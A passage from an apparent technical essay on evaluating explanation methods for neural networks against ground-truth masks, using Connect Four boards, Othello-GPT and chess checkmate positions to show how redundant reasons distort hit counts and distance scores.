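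The hit counts for the board above show how far the rules differ:

| Top three pieces | Hits, union | Hits, best single line | Chance of a complete line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of line A | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Two of line A, one of line B | 3 | 2 | 0% |
| Random three of the six line pieces | 3 | 2.1 | 10% |
| Random three of all 20 pieces | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.18% |

The bottom row is also what the blank removal map would get with random tie-breaking.

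### A larger mask makes guessing easier

Each extra piece in the mask also makes hits more likely for a method that uses no information about lines. On a 20-piece board with two separate lines, union scoring puts six pieces in the mask, and any of the 20 possible triples of those pieces scores three hits. A random ranking's chance of three hits rises from 0.09% with one line to 20 in 1,140, or 1.75%. The own-colour guess's chance of two or more hits rises from 18% to 67%.

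| Completed lines and scoring rule | Three hits, any colour | Two or more, any colour | Three hits, own colour | Two or more, own colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.09% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Five in a row, union | 0.35% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 33% |
| Five in a row, best single line | 0.18% | 7.4% | 1.7% | 28% |
| Two separate lines, union | 1.75% | 20% | 17% | 67% |
| Two separate lines, best single line | 0.18% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 37% |

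Taking the best single line also raises the chance level, because a guess has two targets instead of one, but the increase is much smaller than with the union.

Wins that complete several lines probably don't change the main finding about Shapley sampling, which got two or more hits on at least 75% of the boards. If one board in ten had two separate lines, the own-colour baseline at 20 pieces would rise only from 18% to 23%. Even if every board had two, the baseline would reach 67%, still below 75%. Such wins are more likely to affect smaller differences between methods, and results from any sample that contains many of them.

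### The same failure in Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studies Othello, where the same logic applies. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Othello-GPT is a language model trained to continue lists of moves, without being given a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model.

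The input is a list of moves, so there is no disc to hide. Li and colleagues instead trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each tile from the model's internal activations. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of tiles. To change the colour of a disc, the researchers adjusted the activations until a probe classified the disc as the new colour, repeated this in the later layers, and let the model finish its prediction. In 1,000 test cases with positions that legal play can reach, the predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

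A latent saliency map applies this procedure to every tile in turn:

score of tile s = probability of the move before the change − probability after changing s

This method is single-piece removal, except that it changes the piece's colour instead of hiding it, and it makes the change in the model's internal representation of the board. For the model trained on random games, the high scores fell on exactly the tiles that made the move legal. The maps for a second model, trained on championship games, were more complicated, which makes sense because strong players choose moves for reasons beyond legality.

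In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe when the maps fail. Legality in Othello is an AND within each straight line and an OR across eight directions. If a move traps discs in two directions, changing a disc in one of them leaves the move legal because of the other. The probability should then barely fall, so the tiles that make the move legal get almost no credit. Two separate lines in Connect Four produce the same blank map, but the problem is harder to avoid in Othello, where moves routinely trap discs in several directions. The researchers leave methods for extracting such rules to future work.

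A single line can also contain redundancy. Suppose two white discs lie between the new black disc and an older black one. If the white disc next to the new one turns black, nothing is trapped and the move becomes illegal. If the farther white disc turns black, the nearer one is still trapped and the move stays legal. Accordingly, Li and colleagues find that only the first of several trapped discs contributes, although a human player would name them all. This result depends on flipping discs rather than removing them. Removing the farther disc would break the line, so both discs would have received credit.

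The remaining scores may also be misleading. A model trained on random legal moves should give them roughly equal probability, so each one's probability depends on how many others there are. In the researchers' test cases, changing one disc altered the set of legal moves by 2.12 tiles on average. If ten legal moves become eleven, each falls from 10% to about 9.1%. When a move traps discs in two directions, side effects like this could easily exceed the effect of the discs that make it legal, and an irrelevant tile could get the highest score.

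### How to report these boards

A move can be the only correct one for more than one reason. Each puzzle in *Explain Your Move* has exactly one correct move, for instance, but a checkmate can still contain redundant guards, so it makes sense to check for several reasons in any test of this kind. In Connect Four, the check takes almost no extra work because the program that builds the mask already identifies which lines the move completed.

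Researchers should first publish how many boards have one line, how many have overlapping lines and how many have separate lines. The main comparison of methods should use only the boards with one line, where all the scoring rules agree. Boards where the winning move also blocks an opposing line need their own label, because blocking is a different kind of reason to play the move.

For boards with several lines, the most useful figure is probably the share on which the top three pieces contain a complete line. Testers can report the union hit count alongside it, with the own-colour chance level for masks of that size. A large gap between the share and the union hit count would show that a method often mixes pieces from different lines. To be fair to methods that credit every line equally, testers should also check whether the top six pieces are the six line pieces, and count that as correct.

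Before marking a method down for missing a line, the tester should check whether the network uses that line. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when several reasons lead to the same label, a trained model may have learned only one of them. On the board above, the tester could hide the three pieces of line A and three blue pieces, which is 30% of the colours and well within the training range of PI-50. If the agent still plays column 4, line B is presumably enough for it. Hiding the pieces of line B instead tests line A in the same way. If the agent recognises only line A, a map that leaves out line B is correct about the agent, even though both lines count equally under the rules.

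Methods could also report whole lines instead of scores for single pieces. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) does something similar for Go by scoring groups of stones as well as individual ones. Go players could not work out why the network valued some of these groups, and Go has no simple rule for checking whether the network or the players were right. In Connect Four, a program can check every reported group against the 69 possible lines. Unlike six equal scores, an answer such as "either these three pieces or those three" would also show which pieces belong together.

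## When different reasons support the same move

When one move completes two lines, the ground-truth mask contains the pieces of both. But a move can also have a second reason that the mask leaves out. On this board each side has ten pieces and it is Red's turn:

```
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  R  .  R  .  .
3   .  B  B  *  B  R  .
2   B  R  R  B  B  R  B
1   B  R  R  B  R  B  R
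    1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Column 4 wins for Red by completing the diagonal that rises through column 2, row 1; column 3, row 2; and column 5, row 4. If Red played elsewhere, Blue could take the same square and complete row 3 from column 2 to column 5, so Red's move both wins and blocks. The block doesn't matter under the rules because the game ends before Blue can move again, so the mask holds only the three red pieces. The network may still have chosen column 4 because of the three blue pieces.

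Such a board can arise without either player overlooking a win. When both sides need the same square, neither wants to play directly below it, and whoever runs out of other safe moves has to. (Here Blue has presumably just done so, although other columns were open.)

Wäldchen and colleagues don't report how many of their 500 boards were like this. Their 90% threshold is in line with a recommendation, repeated in the DFKI catalogue, to test explanations only where the model is both correct and confident. But it would not have removed these boards, because a second reason for choosing a column should make a network more confident.

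### How a correct map gets a poor score

Suppose the idealised player chooses column 4 exactly when it sees all three pieces of the red line or all three pieces of the blue row. By the same logic as for two red lines, each of the six pieces has a Shapley value of 1/6, and the other 14 get 0.

If both lines were red, any three of those six pieces would count as three hits against the combined mask. Here the mask contains only three of them. If the tester breaks ties at random, the top three include 1.5 pieces from the mask on average, and all three only 1 time in 20. The map is still a correct description of the player, because the blue pieces are as good a reason for the move as the red ones.

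A real network will rarely weigh the two reasons equally, and then the hit count swings to one extreme or the other. The three made-up networks below all give column 4 a probability of 95% on the full board, and 10% when they can see neither group completely:

| Column 4, only the red line complete | Column 4, only the blue row complete | Shapley value, red line piece | Shapley value, blue row piece | Hits |
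|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 0.158 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.142 | 0.142 | 1.5 on average |
| 85% | 95% | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0 |

All three networks play the same winning move with the same confidence, and the Shapley values are correct for each network. But a difference of ten percentage points in probability on other boards determines whether the method gets a perfect score or zero.

### Evidence from the Frank-Wolfe method

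The Connect Four experiments give some evidence that networks have such second reasons. When Wäldchen and colleagues limited the Frank-Wolfe method to a small set of pieces, it often picked pieces that suggested the right move for a reason other than the winning line. They later call the line pieces "what we consider the important pieces" and contrast them with the pieces that ensure the network makes the right decision.

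We would expect this on the board above. If the red line and the blue row both fully preserve the network's confidence, nothing makes the method favour the red line. With a limit of three pieces, the search then ends with three hits or none, which fits the polarised scores the researchers saw for small sets.

However, they don't specify the other reasons, and some of the small sets may have worked only because of a quirk of the network, since such sets take PI-50 far outside its training range. The observation makes competing reasons plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

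### Defaults and patterns that go with winning

A network can also choose the right column without using any of the reasons for it. PI-50 plays somewhat better than random with every colour hidden, so the layout of the pieces alone provides some information about good moves. If it gave column 4 a probability of 90% from the layout and 95% with all the colours, the Shapley values of all 20 pieces would add up to only 0.05. Small unrelated effects could then easily determine which three pieces rank highest.

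*DT+GNN* (2022) gives an example of a learned default. Its graph neural network is built from decision trees, which people can read. The task was to decide whether a graph contained a house-shaped pattern or a cycle. The network learned only what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* points out, no explanation method can find a pattern that the network doesn't use. A Connect Four network could similarly check the other six columns for urgent moves and play the centre if it finds none. The reason for its move would then be the absence of threats elsewhere, which no set of three pieces represents.

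Clark and colleagues allowed for this in their artificial images. In two of their tasks, one class has a T shape near the top left corner and the other an L shape near the bottom right. A missing T is as informative as a visible L, so they counted both places as important in every image. This works for two fixed places, but a Connect Four mask that included every cell where a threat might have been would cover much of the board.

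The third possibility is a pattern that usually accompanies winning, such as the blue piece at the end of the row, which the strange network in the first section relied on. In this case, a method can score well even when its map is wrong. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) tested this with a graph network trained on biased data, in which the type of background graph tended to correlate with the pattern that defined the class. A good explanation should have exposed the bias, but PGExplainer, one of the methods tested, gave similar explanations for this network and for one trained without the bias. The explanations still closely matched the defining patterns, so anyone scoring PGExplainer against those patterns would have concluded that it worked well.

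### Which answer should count

Clark and colleagues have the clearest case for an external standard. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer or connected to it by construction. This excludes some features that a model uses. For example, part of a photograph's background may show how bright the scene is. The brightness doesn't reveal which object is in the picture, but a model can use it to correct for the lighting and recognise the object more reliably. Clark and colleagues call such features suppressors and consider it undesirable for a method to give them importance.

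They worry that people draw conclusions about the world from these maps. A doctor will probably take a highlighted region in a scan as a sign of disease, and would be misled if the model used that region only to correct the lighting. An external standard can also be obtained without running the model, so the model's odd behaviour on altered inputs can't distort it, as it can distort fidelity measures that work by altering inputs.

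Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead want an explanation to describe the model even when the model is wrong. Under this view, a map that highlights the background is correct if the model relied on the background, and a doctor would want to see that map before trusting the model.

I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, observe that people sometimes want to understand a model and sometimes want to find structure that the model has picked up in the data. They consider both legitimate things to explain. On the board above, "Why is column 4 a winning move?" has one answer, but "Why did the network play column 4?" may have two. Problems arise when a tester uses the answer to the first question to grade a method designed for the second.

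Schuster and Boge also propose agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is trustworthy, provided each method is consistent by itself. The win-and-block board is an awkward case for this proposal. For the idealised player, single-piece removal gives a blank map, the Shapley value marks six pieces, and a search for a minimal sufficient set returns three pieces. Each result is correct by that method's own definition, so the disagreement doesn't mean any method has failed.

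### A ground truth made by removing parts

If the model's behaviour is what counts, a tester needs a way to measure it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), which introduced pictures of 50 artificial bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network, much as hidden colours are not new to PI-50.

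Of the two notions of ground truth in the first section, the 2026 framework adopts the model-based one. It defines the true importance of part j as:

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Here f is the model's output for the input x. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the formula to three types of data:

- **Binary images.** They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and drop species that differ only in colour, which leaves 47. Removing a part sets its pixels to the background value.
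- **Time series.** They trace the outline of each silhouette and record the distance of every point from the centre. To remove a part, they delete it from the picture and trace the outline again, keeping the same centre.
- **Tabular data.** Each input has three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and a formula with known weights determines the class. Nothing disappears here. The intervention lowers one number by a single step.

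The networks for images and tables reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.89 and 0.98, but the model for time series reached only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the ground truth comes from what the model does, not what it should have done. A test based on a winning line, however, needs a network that has learned the game.

They tested nine methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series. The table gives each method's similarity score, which adds up the overlap between the method's map and the ground truth. A perfect match scores 1.

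| Method | Binary images | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, selected regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

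No method did well on all types of data, and on images the measures disagreed. LIME had the lowest similarity but the best AUROC, 0.932, while Gradient's AUROC was at chance level, 0.500. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but then fail to give the right importance to the bird's parts. They say KernelSHAP scored near zero on time series because it treats every time step as a separate feature.

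Gradient's score of 0.980 on tabular data is less impressive than it looks, because the ground truth there is the change in output after a tiny decrease in one number, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The other methods measure the effects of much larger changes, so their lower scores partly reflect a difference in what they measure.

The same applies to the formula as a whole. It is equivalent to single-piece removal, so single-piece removal would get a perfect score if it were added as a tenth method.

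### What the formula does with redundant parts

For the idealised player on the win-and-block board, the formula gives all 20 pieces an importance of 0, just as single-piece removal did with two red lines. A similarity score that scales the ground truth to a total of 1 would then divide by zero.

The result isn't much better when the two reasons are slightly unequal. The first network in the table above gives column 4 a probability of 95% with the red line and 85% with only the blue row. Hiding a red line piece lowers the output by 0.10, and hiding a blue one doesn't change it. After scaling, the ground truth consists entirely of the red line, although the blue row can raise the probability from 10% to 85% by itself. The exact Shapley values, which credit both groups, have a similarity of only 0.56 to this ground truth. For the third network, the ground truth would consist entirely of the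 blue row.

Redundancy is probably common in the bird pictures too. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so most species differ from each other in several parts. If a bird loses its tail, there is an 86% chance that no other species shares its remaining four parts. If it loses its eyes instead, the chance is 96%. An ideal classifier would still be certain of the species in those cases, so the formula would give the missing part no importance. A trained network's output may still fall somewhat, but the fall would reflect the network's imperfections as much as the importance of the part.

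When Hesse and colleagues compare a method's scores with the effect of removing each part, they assume a simplified model that processes every part individually. They acknowledge that the real model may not work this way, but defend the assumption by pointing out that most methods give each feature its own score anyway. All the methods they examined did poorly on this comparison. One of their explanations is that a map with one number per part may be too simple to describe the network.

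*FunnyBirds* also contains tests that handle redundancy better. One compares the highlighted parts with every set of parts that is enough to identify the species, and uses the set with the largest overlap. Others keep only the highlighted parts, or delete them all, and check whether the prediction changes. The 2026 framework adopts the removal formula without these tests. Adding them would be the most direct fix, since a method that shows either the red line or the blue row would then pass the first test.

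### Evaluation without ground truth

Another response is to give up on known answers altogether. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for judging a measure of explanation quality:

- It should allow the right explanation to differ from one input to another.
- It should allow the right explanation to differ from one model to another.
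- It should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike real data.

A winning line satisfies the first and third principles, because the mask changes with the board and computing it doesn't involve the model, but it violates the second. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) develop this point in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* for models that make similar predictions in different ways. If every input has one fixed answer, the test rewards a method for giving the same explanation for all of these models, although telling them apart is a main purpose of explanations. In Connect Four, a network that detects only wins and a network that detects only blocks would both play column 4 here. Both would be tested against the same mask, which would be wrong for the network that detects only blocks.

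Rawal and colleagues don't think the usual alternative is any better. Many fidelity measures alter the input and check whether the explanation predicts how the output changes. For any such measure, the explanation method defined to minimise the measured error will score best by definition. Depending on how the measure alters the input, that method is LIME, SHAP or the gradient. Gradient's 0.980 above has the same problem.

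Their own measure, AXE, uses only real data:

1. Take the n features with the highest scores in the explanation.
2. Find the inputs in the dataset that are most similar to this one in those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs on these neighbours to predict its output on the original input.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and count how often the prediction is right.

AXE was tested on biased models disguised by a known method. The models made credit or criminal justice decisions purely by a protected attribute such as sex or race, but they behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so those methods attributed the decisions to a harmless feature. For all ten such models, AXE scored the correct explanation (0.955 to 1.000) above the misleading ones (0.680 to 0.765). Two measures based on altering the inputs failed for three and seven of the ten models, respectively.

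AXE would also handle the win-and-block board rather well if the tester compared only boards on which the star is the landing square. A good network would choose column 4 on nearly all boards that share the red line and nearly all that share the blue row, so either reason would get a high score. An explanation that mixed two red pieces with one blue piece would score lower, because many boards with those three pieces contain neither the full red line nor the full blue row.

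AXE's weakness is that a feature can predict the output without influencing it. If a certain blue piece nearly always accompanied the winning line in the dataset, AXE would give it a high score even if the network ignored it. Using only real data avoids strange inputs, but it never separates two features that always occur together. The disguised models would have been a harder test if the harmless feature had been closely correlated with the protected one.

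I think the best reply to Rawal and colleagues comes from their own experiments. They could tell that AXE picked the correct explanation only because they knew which attribute each model used. Their introductory example also relies on a known answer, since its model is built to use one of two features and ignore the other. So they needed ground truth to show that AXE, which evaluates explanations without it, works. Their objection applies to a mask that ignores the model, but not to known answers in general. It gives testers a reason to check, before scoring any explanations, that the network uses the pieces in the mask.

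### Checking which reason the network uses

The simplest check is to show the network only the candidate pieces and see whether it still chooses the same move. *GNNInterpreter* tests its explanations of whole classes in a similar way, by feeding the generated pattern to the network and checking whether the class score is close to 1.

The tester can stay within PI-50's training range by showing ten colours, those of the three red line pieces and of seven other pieces that leave the blue row incomplete. If the network plays column 4 for nearly every choice of the other seven, the red line is enough to produce that move. The tester should then also hide the colour of one red line piece. If the network still plays column 4, the move has some other cause, such as a default to that column.

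Even this control isn't conclusive, because a network may guess at the hidden colours. Suppose the tester hides the colours of all six pieces in the red line and the blue row. There are 20 ways to colour them that fit the number of red and blue pieces, and column 4 still wins or blocks in five of these, so it might be a reasonable guess.

Changing pieces' colours instead of hiding them leaves no colour unknown. Swapping a red piece with a blue one keeps the number of each colour the same. Flipping a single piece would leave nine pieces of one colour and eleven of the other, which can't occur in a game. Wäldchen and colleagues note that random arrangements are valid only if the colours are balanced.

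There are 100 possible swaps on the win-and-block board. In 21 of them, a red line piece changes places with a blue piece outside the row, which spoils only the win. Another 21 are meant to spoil only the block, nine spoil both, and 49 leave both intact. The pattern of results shows what the network relies on:

| The network plays column 4 because of | Win spoiled | Block spoiled | Both spoiled |
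|---|---|---|---|
| The win only | Move changes | Move stays | Move changes |
| The block only | Move stays | Move changes | Move changes |
| Either one | Move stays | Move stays | Move changes |
| A default or an unrelated pattern | Move stays | Move stays | Move stays |

For example, swapping the red piece at the bottom of column 2 with the blue piece at the top of that column removes both reasons for playing column 4. If the network still plays column 4, it wasn't relying on either reason.

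A program has to discard swaps that create new threats. If the red piece in column 3, row 4 turns blue, Blue gets a falling diagonal through the star, so playing column 4 still blocks Blue even without the row. Turning the red piece at the top of column 5 blue can give Blue three in a column, and the network would then have a good reason to play in column 5 instead.

These swaps are easy to run, but they test only reasons the tester has thought of. The last row of the table covers all other reasons. One could investigate further by looking for pairs of pieces outside both the line and the row where swapping the two changes the move.

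### Scoring once the reasons are known

If the checks show that either reason is enough, it is fairest to accept any of three masks: the red line, the blue row, or all six pieces together. Using the better score from the first two helps a random ranking only as much as it did with two red lines, and it doesn't help the own-colour guess, which never picks a blue piece.

The tester should accept only reasons that the checks confirm for that network. Otherwise the list of masks could grow until almost any map matches one of them. If a network detects only wins, the tester should still count it as a miss when a method highlights the blue row.

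For comparing methods, it is cleaner to use boards where only one reason supports the move. A program can require that the winning move completes exactly one line and that the opponent has no line to complete on the same square. This removes every win-and-block board without running the network. To also exclude boards where the network picks the column by default or because of an unrelated pattern, the tester can swap all three line pieces with blue pieces elsewhere and keep the board only if the network no longer picks that column.

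Swapping the three pieces together is better than swapping them one by one. Keeping only boards where each single swap changes the move would select exactly those on which single-piece removal works, giving that method an unfair advantage. Even with the joint swap, the selected boards depend on the network, so two networks will have different test sets. Researchers should publish how many boards each condition removed. If the joint swap removed half the boards, that would be an important finding about the network, regardless of the hit counts on the remaining boards.

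## Ground truth from removing pieces in chess

In Connect Four, the pieces that matter are the ones in the winning line. Chess has no such line, so a tester has to choose a rule for what counts as a reason. Mücke and Pfahler chose three rules for their chess dataset. For checkmate, they remove one piece at a time and check what changes, which is also how one of the tested explanation methods works.

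### Three classes and three masks

A king under attack is in check. If the player has no legal move that ends the attack, it is checkmate and the game is over. The network classifies a position as no check, check or checkmate, so the explanation has to account for that label rather than for a choice of move.

The positions come from Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its players' games. Mücke and Pfahler drew random positions from May 2021 games that ended in checkmate. Checks are rarer than positions without check, and checkmates are rarer still, so they accepted a larger share of the rarer classes. This gave them 9,998,984 positions without check, 9,996,870 with check and 10,004,146 checkmates.

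They have one rule for each class, and each rule marks some of the board's 64 squares:

- No check: all squares that the opponent controls, meaning that an opposing piece could move or capture there. The king stands on none of them, which proves that it isn't in check.
- Check: the start and end squares of all legal moves. A single legal move proves that the check isn't checkmate.
- Checkmate: all pieces whose removal would end the checkmate. These can be attackers, pieces that protect an attacker, pieces that guard an escape square, or the king's own pieces standing in its way.

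Mücke and Pfahler call these masks "near ground-truth" because a position can have many equally valid explanations, and they selected only some. For example, the squares the opponent controls explain a check just as well, since the king stands on one of them. Mücke and Pfahler therefore computed all three masks for every position, whatever its class, and let the user choose which to use.

The choice matters most for check. The check mask includes the checking piece only if the player can capture it, so a method that highlights the checking piece is often wrong by this standard. The mask shows why the position isn't checkmate rather than why it is check. The checkmate mask is the closest to a winning line in Connect Four, because it marks pieces that make the label correct.

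### Two guards for one square

The removal rule has a gap when two pieces do the same job. In this position, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K for king, R for rook, P for pawn):

```
8   R  .  .  .  .  .  .  k
7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  p
6   .  .  .  .  .  P  .  P
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
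1   .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

The rook on a8 attacks along the whole top row, so Black's king on h8 is in check. The king can't move to any of its three neighbouring squares. The rook covers g8, Black's own pawn occupies h7, and both white pawns cover g7, because pawns capture one square diagonally forward. Black can't capture the rook or block its attack either, so this is checkmate.

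| Removed | Result | In the mask? |
|---|---|---|
| Rook on a8 | The king is no longer in check | Yes |
| Black pawn on h7 | The king can go to h7 | Yes |
| White pawn on f6 | Still checkmate, because the pawn on h6 covers g7 | No |
| White pawn on h6 | Still checkmate, because the pawn on f6 covers g7 | No |
| Both white pawns | The king can go to g7 | The rule never tests pairs |

(Without the pawn on h6, Black's pawn could advance, but that wouldn't stop the check.)

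The mask therefore contains the rook and the black pawn, and nothing in it explains why the king can't go to g7. Single-piece removal fails in the same way when Connect Four has two winning lines, but here the failure affects the ground truth itself. As with five in a row, the mate has two minimal sufficient sets, each containing the rook, the black pawn and one white pawn. The rook and the black pawn each have a Shapley value of 5/12, and the white pawns have 1/12 each.

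The gap also appears in the paper's own examples. In one, a black queen on h5 mates a white king on h3. A black knight on g4 guards the escape square h2, but the queen also guards it because her line of attack continues through the king's square. The position is still checkmate without the knight, so the rule leaves the knight out. In another, a queen on h7 mates a king on g8. The king's own pawn occupies f7, but the queen also covers that square, so the pawn isn't essential either.

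Chess composers call a mate pure when only one piece attacks the king and each neighbouring square is unavailable to the king for exactly one reason. In a pure mate, the removal rule marks every piece that contributes. Mücke and Pfahler introduce their data with a pure mate in which all nine pieces involved are essential. In ordinary games, however, pure mates occur only by accident, so redundant guards are probably common among the ten million checkmates in the dataset.

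### The experiment

Mücke and Pfahler trained a convolutional network with 782,851 parameters that correctly classified 99.02% of 10,000 held-out positions. An ordinary chess program can classify these positions perfectly, but they wanted a trained network whose decisions they could explain. The network's input has twelve grids, one for each type and colour of piece, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands.

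Mücke and Pfahler took the explanation methods from Captum, a software library. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. An empty board is a natural baseline for this encoding. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the map from Guided Backpropagation by a coarser map from one of the network's convolutional layers. Mücke and Pfahler applied it to the first and last of these layers.

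Feature ablation here removes one piece at a time. According to Captum's *Feature Ablation*, it replaces each input number separately by default. Changing a 1 to a 0 takes one piece off the board. Occlusion normally blanks out a whole region, but its results are identical to ablation's in every table, so the region here was presumably a single number. The two count as one method below.

Mücke and Pfahler report three distances between a map and its mask. The Chebyshev distance is the largest error on any one square, and the Euclidean distance combines the errors on all squares. The correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between map and mask, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no linear relation. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. These are the averages for checkmate:

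| Method | Chebyshev | Euclidean | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 6.70 | 10.22 | 0.049 |
| Input times gradient | 3.90 | 4.85 | 0.281 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.95 | 2.78 | 0.301 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 19.03 | 29.27 | 0.394 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, last layer | 7.82 | 11.70 | 0.400 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | 2.12 | 3.01 | 0.410 |
| Gradient | 5.36 | 14.17 | 0.534 |

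Mücke and Pfahler conclude that Integrated Gradients is closest to the mask for checkmate, and that Guided Grad-CAM also does very well there and is the closest method overall. For checkmate, the first two columns fit these conclusions. In the third, feature ablation is far ahead of every other method and both versions of Guided Grad-CAM are near the bottom, a reversal the paper doesn't discuss.

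### Why the distances disagree

Most of the reversal comes from scale. The network's last layer is linear, so its outputs can be much larger than 1. Suppose a checkmate has three essential pieces and removing any one of them lowers the checkmate output by 7.7. Ablation then gives 7.7 to each of the three and 0 to every other square, which is the right pattern. But the mask has a 1 for each essential piece, so the Chebyshev distance is 6.7 and the Euclidean distance is 11.6. These are close to ablation's actual distances.

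Integrated Gradients probably avoids this penalty because its scores add up to the difference between the output for the board and the output for the baseline. Ablation can assign the full drop in output to each essential piece.

The best Euclidean distance in the table, an average of 2.78 for Integrated Gradients, isn't impressive. A blank map has a distance of √k from a mask with k marked squares, so its distance exceeds 2.78 only when the mask has eight or more. In each of the four example mates that Mücke and Pfahler print together, the removal rule marks three pieces apart from the mated king, so a blank map would have a distance of 1.73, or 2 if the king counts. The nine-piece mate has a large enough mask to exceed 2.78, but the paper doesn't report the average mask size.

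The effect of scale can also be removed with a formula. If a map has a correlation of r with the mask, then the best possible rescaling and shifting of its scores brings the Euclidean distance down to:

√( (1 − r²) · (k − k²/64) )

For a mask with three pieces, a method with ablation's average correlation would have a Euclidean distance of 0.52, and one with Integrated Gradients' average correlation would have a distance of 1.21. Ablation is then closer by both distance and correlation. Mücke and Pfahler evidently rescaled the maps only for their pictures.

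Mücke and Pfahler also computed the cosine distance but dropped it because it was almost 1 in all cases, which casts some doubt on the correlations. If two maps are zero on most squares and have a correlation of 0.95, their cosine distance should be around 0.05. One of the two calculations is probably either wrong or incompletely described in the paper. Still, there is good reason to expect ablation to match this particular mask.

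### A mask that favours its own method

The mask and the method compute almost the same thing:

mask value of piece i = mate(board) − mate(board without i)

ablation score of piece i = f(board) − f(board without i)

Here mate is 1 for a checkmate and 0 otherwise, and f is the network's output for checkmate. If the network follows the rules on boards with one piece missing, mate and f differ only in scale. The close match between ablation and the ground truth is therefore stronger evidence that the network is accurate on those boards than that ablation explains it well.

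On the board with the two white pawns, ablation would give no credit to either pawn and still match the mask perfectly. A map that gives all four pieces the same score is arguably a better explanation, but its correlation distance from the mask is 0.30, the same as the average for Integrated Gradients. The exact Shapley values have a distance of only 0.02 because they give the white pawns little credit.

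Mücke and Pfahler suggest replacing the trained network with an oracle, a program that always gives the right class, to keep the model's mistakes out of the test. But ablation, a black-box method, would then reproduce the checkmate mask exactly on every board, so its perfect score would mean nothing.

The Connect Four mask doesn't have this bias because it comes from the definition of a line of four, not from removing pieces. A method that misses redundant pieces therefore scores lower. A similar chess mask would mark every piece that attacks the king or closes a neighbouring square, whether or not another piece does the same. A simpler option is to test only on pure mates, where this rule and the removal rule agree. Ablation would probably still do well there, but no longer because the mask also misses redundant pieces.

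The ablation result is still useful evidence about the network. In the example with the white king on h3, all four gradient-based methods that Mücke and Pfahler examined clearly highlighted the king and the black queen. None gave much weight to the black pawn on f4, which guards an escape square, or to the white pawn on g2, which blocks one, although both are essential. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the methods may pick up that a queen near the king often means checkmate but miss subtler rules.

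The ablation results suggest that the fault lies with the gradient-based methods rather than the network, because their maps understate pieces that the network uses. On a mask with three pieces, a map that shows only one of them has a correlation distance of 0.43, and a map that shows two has 0.19. Ablation's average of 0.049 suggests that it usually found all of the pieces. If so, removing a pawn like those on f4 and g2 does change the network's output.

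### Why every method fails on "no check"

The correlation distances look quite different for the other two classes. A dash means that the paper gives no value:

| Method | No check | Check | Checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.016 | 0.623 | 0.049 |
| Input times gradient | 1.046 | 0.605 | 0.281 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.047 | 0.577 | 0.301 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.953 | 0.493 | 0.394 |
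| Gradient | 0.921 | 0.575 | 0.534 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.912 | – | 0.400 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | – | – | 0.410 |

On positions without check, every method's maps are at most very weakly related to the mask. Mücke and Pfahler take this as a sign that the network uses other criteria, and add that it is harder to explain why a position is not check than why it is. They may be right, but the maps would have matched these masks poorly for almost any network.

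Many of the squares in the mask are empty. The network's inputs encode pieces, so all twelve inputs for an empty square are already 0. Ablation with a baseline of 0 therefore changes nothing there and gives a score of exactly 0. Input times gradient also gives 0, as does Integrated Gradients if its baseline is an empty board. These three methods have the worst correlations on "no check" and the best on checkmate, where the mask contains only pieces.

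The network also does not need most of the information in the mask. A king is not in check if no opposing piece attacks its square, regardless of which squares the opponent controls at the far end of the board.

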